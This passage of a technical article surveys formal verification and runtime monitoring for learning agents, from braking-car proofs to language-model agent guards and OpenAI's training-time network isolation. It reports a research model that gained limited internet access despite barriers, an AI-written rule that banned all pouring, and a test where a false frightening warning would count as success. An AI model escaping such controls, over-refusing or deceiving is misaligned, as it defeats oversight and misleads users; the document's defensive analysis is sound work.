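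Selvaraj and colleagues catch the fault by requiring that, from every state in the proof's invariant, the model allow the obstacle to stay still. The invariant "the car has not passed the obstacle" doesn't meet this condition, but "the car can still stop before the obstacle" does. The faulty controller doesn't keep the car within this smaller set of states, so its proof fails. A corrected controller also counts the distance needed to brake after accelerating, and its proof succeeds. In the example, it would require 1.67 m before letting the car move.

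### Vary each assumption

The designer can then vary each number in the specification and see how the safe set changes. For the car at 20 m/s, the basic stopping distance is 40 m.

| Change | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| True speed is 21 m/s | 44 m |
| Car reacts after 0.5 s | 50 m |
| Road slopes down at 10% | 50 m |
| Tyres allow 3 m/s² instead of 5 | 67 m |
| All four together | 120 m |

Braking has the largest effect here, so measuring the road's grip is worth more effort than buying a better speed sensor. Adding up the separate effects of the changes gives a distance of about 91 m, but the changes together require 120 m, so a designer who varies only one assumption at a time will underestimate the danger.

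Koopman and colleagues did a similar calculation for two cars at 25 m/s, varying how hard each could brake. The safe gap was 1.4 m when the rear car had excellent brakes and the front car had poor ones, and 727 m when the rear car was on ice and the front car could stop instantly. A single rule based on the worst case would keep cars more than 700 m apart even on dry roads.

One proposal is to divide a car's operating conditions into segments, such as dry level road and icy hill, and prove safety separately for each. The car follows the rule for its current segment and needs a cautious rule for conditions outside every segment. The main remaining uncertainty is whether the car has identified its segment correctly. A team can test each segment physically at its calculated worst case.

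### Replay past incidents

Recorded incidents show whether the failure conditions cover harms that have occurred. An engineer evaluates each signed function on the recorded states and notes when it turns negative. If none of the functions turns negative when someone gets hurt, a failure condition is missing. If a function turns negative only on impact, its failure condition may be correct, but a monitor should use the safety value function instead.

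A replay can also show that the log lacks a necessary variable, such as the position of the person under the car in the Cruise accident. Replaying ordinary trips also helps, because a condition that flags thousands of harmless ones is probably too strict.

### Search for failures in simulation

Records contain only what has already happened, so falsification searches for new runs that break the specification. A program simulates a run, calculates its robustness margin, and changes the starting state or the disturbances to lower the margin. If the margin drops below zero, the run breaks the specification. Falsification works on much larger systems than proof does, but a search that finds no failures doesn't establish that the system is safe.

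The run with the worst margin may also be a freak event. Another car can always swerve into a lane at the last moment, and no policy can prevent every such crash. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that searches for the most likely failure instead. A crash that needs three independent sensor errors in a row, each with a probability of 0.01, has a one-in-a-million chance of happening. A crash that needs a single gust with a probability of 0.001 is a thousand times more likely, so engineers should look at it first.

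The search is a reinforcement learning problem in which a second agent chooses the disturbances. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its disturbances. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, which a learning algorithm can maximise like any other return. One version of the method only needs to run the simulator and control its random numbers, so it can test software whose internal workings are hidden.

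Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues used adaptive stress testing on prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They also searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed and its predecessor, TCAS, did not. The same comparison could find failures that a retrained policy has and the old version didn't. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), deep reinforcement learning found more probable failures than the earlier tree search, and did so more efficiently. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) reports a predicted flight path that ran about 3 nautical miles past the waypoint where it should have ended.

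### When the model checker finds nothing

Le, Shefin and colleagues combined model checking with falsification in *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (June 2025). They grouped recorded states into a small graph and checked it with Storm, the probability-calculating program described earlier. They then searched from the riskiest recorded states, favouring situations that the records covered poorly. Two of their test problems, Maze and Navigation2, require an agent to reach a goal without hitting walls or obstacles.

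| Violations found | Maze | Navigation2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guided search | 94 | 86 |
| Guided search, after adding a shield | 63 | 57 |
| Storm, after adding a shield | 0 | 0 |

Without the shield, Storm found between 5 and 11 violations in each test problem. With the shield, Storm's result would have passed the policy, but the search still found dozens of violations. Storm can only check the graph it receives, and this graph contained only behaviour that the records covered. With a simpler method of grouping states, Storm found only two violations in Navigation2 and none in the other problems, even without a shield.

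These counts don't measure how often the agent would fail in use. The search records a violation when a learned risk estimate exceeds a threshold, so some recorded violations may come from errors in the estimate. The search also alters states directly, without checking that the agent could reach them. An engineer should replay each violation from an allowed starting state before trying to repair the policy.

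Le and colleagues guarantee that their method misses a violation with at most a chosen probability, provided that every unsafe run either appears in the graph or begins in a state that the graph marks as high-risk. A graph built from incomplete records may not meet this condition. On a third problem, insulin dosing for a simulated diabetes patient, a competing search found the most violations, though these were closer to situations already in the records.

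### Check the model while the agent runs

No amount of testing before release can ensure that the road will match the model on a particular day. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, therefore derive two run-time checks from a safety proof:

- The controller monitor checks that the proof permits the chosen action in the current state.
- The model monitor checks that the resulting motion matches the equations in the proof. For a car with acceleration a over a time t, the new speed should be v + at and the new position p + vt + ½at².

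A theorem prover generates the two checks and proves them correct. If the model monitor never fires, the agent stays safe while it learns, whatever learning algorithm it uses.

In a simulated cruise-control task, the learned policies were tested from 12,848 starting states where a crash was avoidable. After 100,000 training steps, the ordinary agent crashed from 10,492 of them and the monitored agent crashed from none. But from 12,375 of the starting states (96%), the monitored agent fell so far behind that it lost the car in front, which the safety condition didn't prohibit.

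A monitor can also detect a wrong assumption too late. Suppose the car brakes hard 40 m from the wall on the wet road. The model predicts that its speed will fall from 20 to 15 m/s in the first second, but it falls only to 17. If speed readings are accurate to 5%, the monitor needs about 0.8 seconds to reliably detect the difference. But the car needed 67 m to stop, so it was already too close to the wall when it started to brake. The system therefore has to check the road's grip before relying on it. Koopman and colleagues suggest applying the brakes occasionally, though light braking doesn't show whether hard braking will work.

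### What to do when the monitor fires

In the 2018 method, the agent may choose any action once the model monitor fires, because the proof no longer justifies restricting it. A variant instead rewards the agent for returning to conditions that the model describes. Neither method guarantees safety after the monitor fires, but under the largest disturbance tested, the variant crashed from 34 starting states and the original from 41.

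In *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2019) call this kind of patching unprincipled. They recommend that the system work out why its prediction failed, build a corrected model, and derive a newly proved controller from it. Their experiments with this approach were exploratory.

A more developed approach is to prepare several models in advance. In Fulton and Platzer's *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the agent takes only actions that are safe under every remaining model, and drops any model that the data contradict. For example, a car might start with one model in which it can brake at 5 m/s² and another in which it can brake at only 3 m/s². It keeps 67 m clear until a braking test rules out the model with weaker braking, after which 40 m is enough. In a cruise-control simulation with an unknown error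 in the acceleration, this method had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, while the 2018 method had 204.

The guarantee requires one of the models to be accurate throughout. If it starts to rain after the car has dropped the 3 m/s² model, the remaining model is wrong. In one experiment, Fulton and Platzer restored all the models at the start of each new subtask, and a designer could do the same whenever the weather changes.

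The published algorithm also has a condition that can become trivially true. If the data contradict every model, no model is left, so every action counts as safe under all the remaining models. The designer has to add a fallback for that case, such as slowing down under the most cautious rule proved in advance.

### How one broken assumption affects others

Van Wesel and Goodloe, who specified the learned gearbox, sort assumptions into four layers. An assumption can depend on any layer above its own in this table.

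| Layer | Gearbox assumption | Can the system check it while running? |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Slopes are at most 20% | Usually, with an accelerometer |
| Platform | Readings are accurate to within 5% | With difficulty, since this needs an independent measurement |
| Data | Similar inputs have similar outputs | It can check the range of each reading, but seldom the statistical properties |
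| Algorithm | The learning converges | Only roughly, from the total reward |

Van Wesel and Goodloe note that a sensor's accuracy may hold only within a certain temperature range. Suppose a very cold night increases the error in the gearbox's engine-speed sensor from 5% to 10%. The designer had set the limit at a reading of 5,500 RPM to keep the engine below 6,000 RPM. A reading just under 5,500 can now come from an engine turning at about 6,100 RPM, so the engine can exceed 6,000 RPM without any alarm.

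If the gearbox is still learning, the false readings also enter its training data and can distort its choices even after the weather warms up and the sensor is accurate again. A thermometer would have detected the cold that caused the false readings, which is a good reason to monitor environment assumptions first. But the thermometer is part of the platform, so the system also needs a way to detect when the thermometer fails.

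### Before accepting "verified safe"

A reviewer should ask for the following in writing.

| Item | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Failure conditions | Each harm considered, its exact test, and the harms left out |
| Assumptions | The starting states, the numbers used for the environment, and how far each can change before the proof fails |
| Horizon | The number of steps or seconds covered, and whether the agent can still avoid failure afterwards |
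| Claim | No failure in any run, or a probability limit with the distribution of situations behind it |
| Tool limits | What the tool leaves out, such as rounding or sensor error, and every case it left undecided |
| Monitors | What checks each assumption, how quickly it reacts, and what the agent then does |
| Owner | A named person who decides which checks to repeat after a change |

The reviewer should also check whether the proof covers the software that will run on the machine. In their 2019 experiments, Fulton and Platzer translated the monitors into Python by hand, and a proof about the original formula can't rule out a mistake in the translation. They point to a separate tool chain that produces verified programs.

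The owner matters because small changes can invalidate a proof. Fulton and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the fatal Uber crash in Arizona as warnings against assuming that a modified system is as safe as the original. For the braking car, new tyres or a heavier load would require measuring the braking rate again, and further training would require verifying the new policy.

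## Safe states for language-model agents

The braking car's state consists of two numbers, and simple arithmetic gives the result of every action. An agent built on a language model is much harder to describe. It reads and writes text, and software turns some of what it writes into actions, such as running a program, sending an email or buying something. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, so a designer still has to work out which states count as failures and whether the agent can reach them.

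*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. The transfer is routine if Bob is the user's son, but the money goes to the wrong person if the agent picks a new employee with the same name. The state that separates these cases includes the conversation, the contact list and the bank's records, and the agent sees only part of it. Nobody has a transition model that covers the bank, the recipient and the user. Whether a transfer counts as a failure also depends on what the user meant, which no sensor measures.

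Verification programs can handle only very small transformers, so a proof about the model itself isn't yet possible. Researchers have instead tried to check and correct the model's actions from outside.

### Rules for tool calls

AgentSpec is a small language for writing rules about what an agent may do. Each rule has a triggering event, a condition to check and a response. For the transfer, the event is any transfer the agent is about to make, the condition is that the recipient isn't a family member, and the response is to ask the user. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a preset action, or tell the model which rule it was about to break so it can plan again. Like a post-shield, the check runs after the model has chosen an action and before the action takes effect. It takes a few milliseconds.

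Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, such as posting sensitive files online. The agent wrote programs for 422 of them, and hand-written rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. The rules flagged 91% when two categories were excluded in which the programs lacked the bug that the instructions asked for. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run because they were harmless. Every instruction was risky, so the results don't show how often the rules would interrupt ordinary programming.

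A second test used a simulated household robot. Without rules, it carried out up to 79% of the dangerous tasks, depending on the category, and with rules it carried out none. The share of safe tasks it completed fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule, which stops the robot from pouring liquid onto anything that isn't on a list of objects that may get wet, covered 96 of the 250 dangerous tasks. If the list leaves out a plant, the robot refuses to water it, which is a better mistake than pouring water on an unfamiliar appliance.

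Language models can also write such rules, but the rules have the same weakness as the temporal-logic formulas these models write. OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, wrote rules for the household robot. Of the tasks these rules blocked, 95.6% were dangerous, but the rules blocked only 71.0% of all dangerous tasks. Given the vague requirement not to pour liquids in ways that cause unsafe results, o1 banned all pouring. Its rules for the coding agent sometimes protected only the files in its examples.

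Even a correct rule can act too late if it checks one action at a time. Suppose a robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on, but is allowed to turn on the stove and to fetch a package from the front porch. A rule that fires after ten minutes detects the violation but doesn't prevent it. A robot nine minutes' walk from the kitchen would have needed a warning much earlier to get back in time.

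### Estimating risk from past runs

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, a system first released as Pro2Guard, use this stove example to argue for earlier warnings. ProbGuard works as follows:

1. An expert chooses yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is one state.
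2. The agent performs tasks while software records the sequence of states.
3. The software counts how often each state follows each other state, which gives a Markov chain.
4. During later tasks, a model checker uses the chain to calculate the probability that the agent will never reach a failure from its present state. This is the same kind of calculation as for the skidding car.
5. If the probability is below a threshold, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

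The chain replaces the missing transition model. It only has to describe what the agent tends to do next, not how the language model reasons.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested this on a simulated household agent that used GPT-4o-mini, with 30 recorded runs for each task.

| Response | Required probability of staying safe | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 40.6% | 59.4% |
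| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the model | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

In nearly nine out of ten runs at the strictest setting, the agent did no harm but also didn't finish its task. Warning the model kept it far more useful, but one run in seven was still unsafe because the model can ignore or misunderstand a warning.

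Some of the unnecessary stops may come from a lack of data. ProbGuard adds one to the count of every transition that the expert considers possible, so that an unrecorded failure doesn't get a probability of zero. Suppose a state appears five times in the records and three states could follow it, one of them a failure that never occurred. The estimated probability of that failure is (0 + 1)/(5 + 3), or 12.5%. With a threshold of 0.9, the monitor would intervene even though all five recorded visits were harmless.

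The team also tried the method on Apollo, a driving system that doesn't use a language model. At a threshold of 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms on safe drives, but in three of seven scenarios its warning came less than a second before the violation. At 0.7, the longest warning was 38.7 seconds, but the monitor raised an alarm on every safe drive, so the long warning is not evidence that it can tell unsafe drives from safe ones.

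Thirty runs are too few for a statistical guarantee. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that the household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs to give 95% confidence that the estimated probability is within 10 percentage points of the true one. Even then, the guarantee would hold only if the chosen facts capture everything that affects the risk. If the pan's contents matter and the chosen facts don't include them, more runs won't help. Each update to the language model would also require new runs.

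### Recovering instead of refusing

When a safety check on a language model detects danger, the model usually refuses. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) points out that refusing can itself cause harm. If an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle at high speed, declining to produce the next steering command doesn't stop the car.

They define failure by outcomes, not by the agent's wording. For a shopping agent, the signed function is h = budget − cart total at checkout. Suppose the budget is $50 and the cart holds items costing $30, $30, $25 and $10. The agent has time to remove two of them. Removing both $30 items leaves a total of $35. If the agent removes the $10 item first, the lowest total it can still reach is $55, which is over budget. The cart is then irrecoverable, like the braking car at (2, 3), even though removing an item looked sensible and the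 agent hasn't spent anything yet.

Their system, ReGuard, learns a safety value function over a language model's internal representation of the text, much as the Skittles filter learned one over camera images. A simulator supplies the margins during training. Once deployed, ReGuard replaces any proposed action whose value isn't positive with the action that has the highest value. It doesn't need access to the main agent's weights, so one trained copy can protect several models.

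In the main test, each controller had to steer a simulated car past obstacles using only a written description of its surroundings.

| Controller | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned filter that receives the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Policy trained on another language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
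| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard uses a model with only a billion parameters, so training on outcomes compensated for a large difference in size here. Newer general models may do much better without special training. GPT-4o already matched ReGuard in the shopping test, where both stayed within budget for seven of eight starting carts.

ReGuard's estimates were too optimistic. It flagged as unsafe only 56% of the actions from which its own recovery attempt then failed. The discount in its training equation, which comes from Fisac and colleagues, may be partly responsible, because it can only raise the value of a state from which failure is unavoidable.

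The team also compared ReGuard with a monitor that predicted only whether the next action would cause a failure and, if so, stopped the agent. This monitor had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it stopped the agent, as if a moving car could freeze in place. Agents with this monitor reached the goal no more often than unprotected agents. Adding a good recovery policy hardly helped, because the monitor usually handed over control when recovery was no longer possible.

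In a third test, ReGuard could only give advice to a driver simulated by a language model. The driver's failure rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4%, but a driver who listened only to urgent advice still failed 57.1% of the time. Because the researchers gave ReGuard the correct manoeuvre in its prompt, this test measured how well it could persuade the driver. Only collisions and leaving the road counted as failures, so a false statement that frightened the driver into steering correctly would count as a success. A designer who wants honest advice has to add a condition that requires it.

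That condition would be hard to train on. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a simulator that reliably reports harmful outcomes, and that many tasks don't have one. Software can add up the prices in a cart, but it can't easily determine whether an email misled someone.

### No live internet during training

Some useful conditions don't depend on meaning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, covers the company's safeguards from training to release, including a rule that a model in training must not reach the live internet. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that the models use a stored copy of the web instead.

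In temporal logic, the condition could be:

G(in training → ¬live connection)

The designer could define a live connection precisely as any exchange of data between the model's computing environment and a computer that isn't on a fixed list. The list would include the computer that holds the stored copy, but not public websites. A rule against live connections is then a safety property that network equipment can check without interpreting what the model writes.

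EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* describes how the company enforces the rule. Network barriers are meant to keep models off the internet. If a model connects anyway, the system automatically alerts security staff and pauses the work. A separate control system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and the output also stops if that control system becomes unavailable. Stopping is a much better fallback here than for a car at speed, since a paused training run seldom endangers anyone.

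The alarm responds only after a failure, so it limits the damage but doesn't prevent the violation. From September 20 to October 1, 2026, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models because monitors had detected a research model with limited internet access, so the failure state was reachable. The company has since had teams of its own models try to get past the barriers, which is a form of falsification, but it doesn't claim that the barriers are impossible to breach.

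The condition also leaves out a good deal:

- A model could delete or corrupt files on a computer that is on the list.
- It could learn something dangerous from the stored pages.
- An employee could copy its output to a public website.
- After further safety tests, employees use the model with access to the internet and company systems. A model can obey the rule throughout training and cause harm on the first day after it ends.

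Each of these needs its own failure condition. The second condition is much harder to write than the rule about connections, because the system would have to recognise what makes knowledge dangerous.

### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes that advanced AI systems should have quantitative safety guarantees. A guarantee has three parts: a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines acceptable behaviour, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification in the world model. This applies the method used for the braking car to AI in general. In ProbGuard, a small example, the Markov chain is the world model, the list of unsafe states is the specification, and the model checker is the verifier.

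Critics object that nobody can write the world model or the specification for the harms that matter most. Suppose an agent designs new chemical compounds. Proving that none of them will injure anyone would require a world model that predicts what each compound does in a human body, and biology has no complete set of rules for that. Even with such rules, the proof would require accurate data about who will come into contact with each compound and their health. The specification would also have to define injury broadly enough to cover effects nobody has thought of.

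Under the proposal, the world model needs only enough detail for the specification in question, and it can over-approximate whatever is unknown. This works well for narrow conditions. For example, proving that the chemistry agent never starts a synthesis without a signed approval requires a model of the laboratory's software but not of biology. However, the person who signs must still judge whether the compound is safe. Over-approximation can also rule out harmless actions. If the model allows the recipient of an email to respond in any way, no email is provably harmless, and the agent can't send any.

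Supporters also argue that the slow adoption of formal methods so far is a poor guide to the future, because AI will bring both stronger attackers and more powerful mathematical tools. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk in favour of the approach, describes a program that extracts the algorithm a neural network has learned, rewrites it as ordinary code and proves it correct. In the talk's example, the network adds numbers, and the proof covers all numbers, not just those in the training data. The speaker calls this a toy example, but it shows that a learned algorithm doesn't have to stay inside a network that nobody can analyse. Unlike addition, however, harm to people has no complete and undisputed specification. Better tools mainly strengthen the verifier, while the objection concerns the world model and the specification.

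Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, takes a position between the two sides. He favors formal verification as one method among several, but thinks many papers substantially overstate what it can do. The evidence from cars and aircraft supports this view. Proofs there have been valuable where the harm was measurable and the motion was well understood, but they have not covered wet roads or badly chosen starting states.

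Work on the missing world models is at an early stage. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model together with a simpler symbolic version of it, so that a verifier can work on the symbolic version while the agent keeps learning. Earlier studies cited in the paper measured the error that such a simplification introduces, but the combined system is still a plan. In the survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), Yu warns that accurate predictions don't make a world model safe to rely on. Errors can also enter through its observations, its memory, and how it evaluates plans and learns from feedback.

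AI companies have begun to aim for something less strict than a proof. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI says it is working towards this goal and acknowledges that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.
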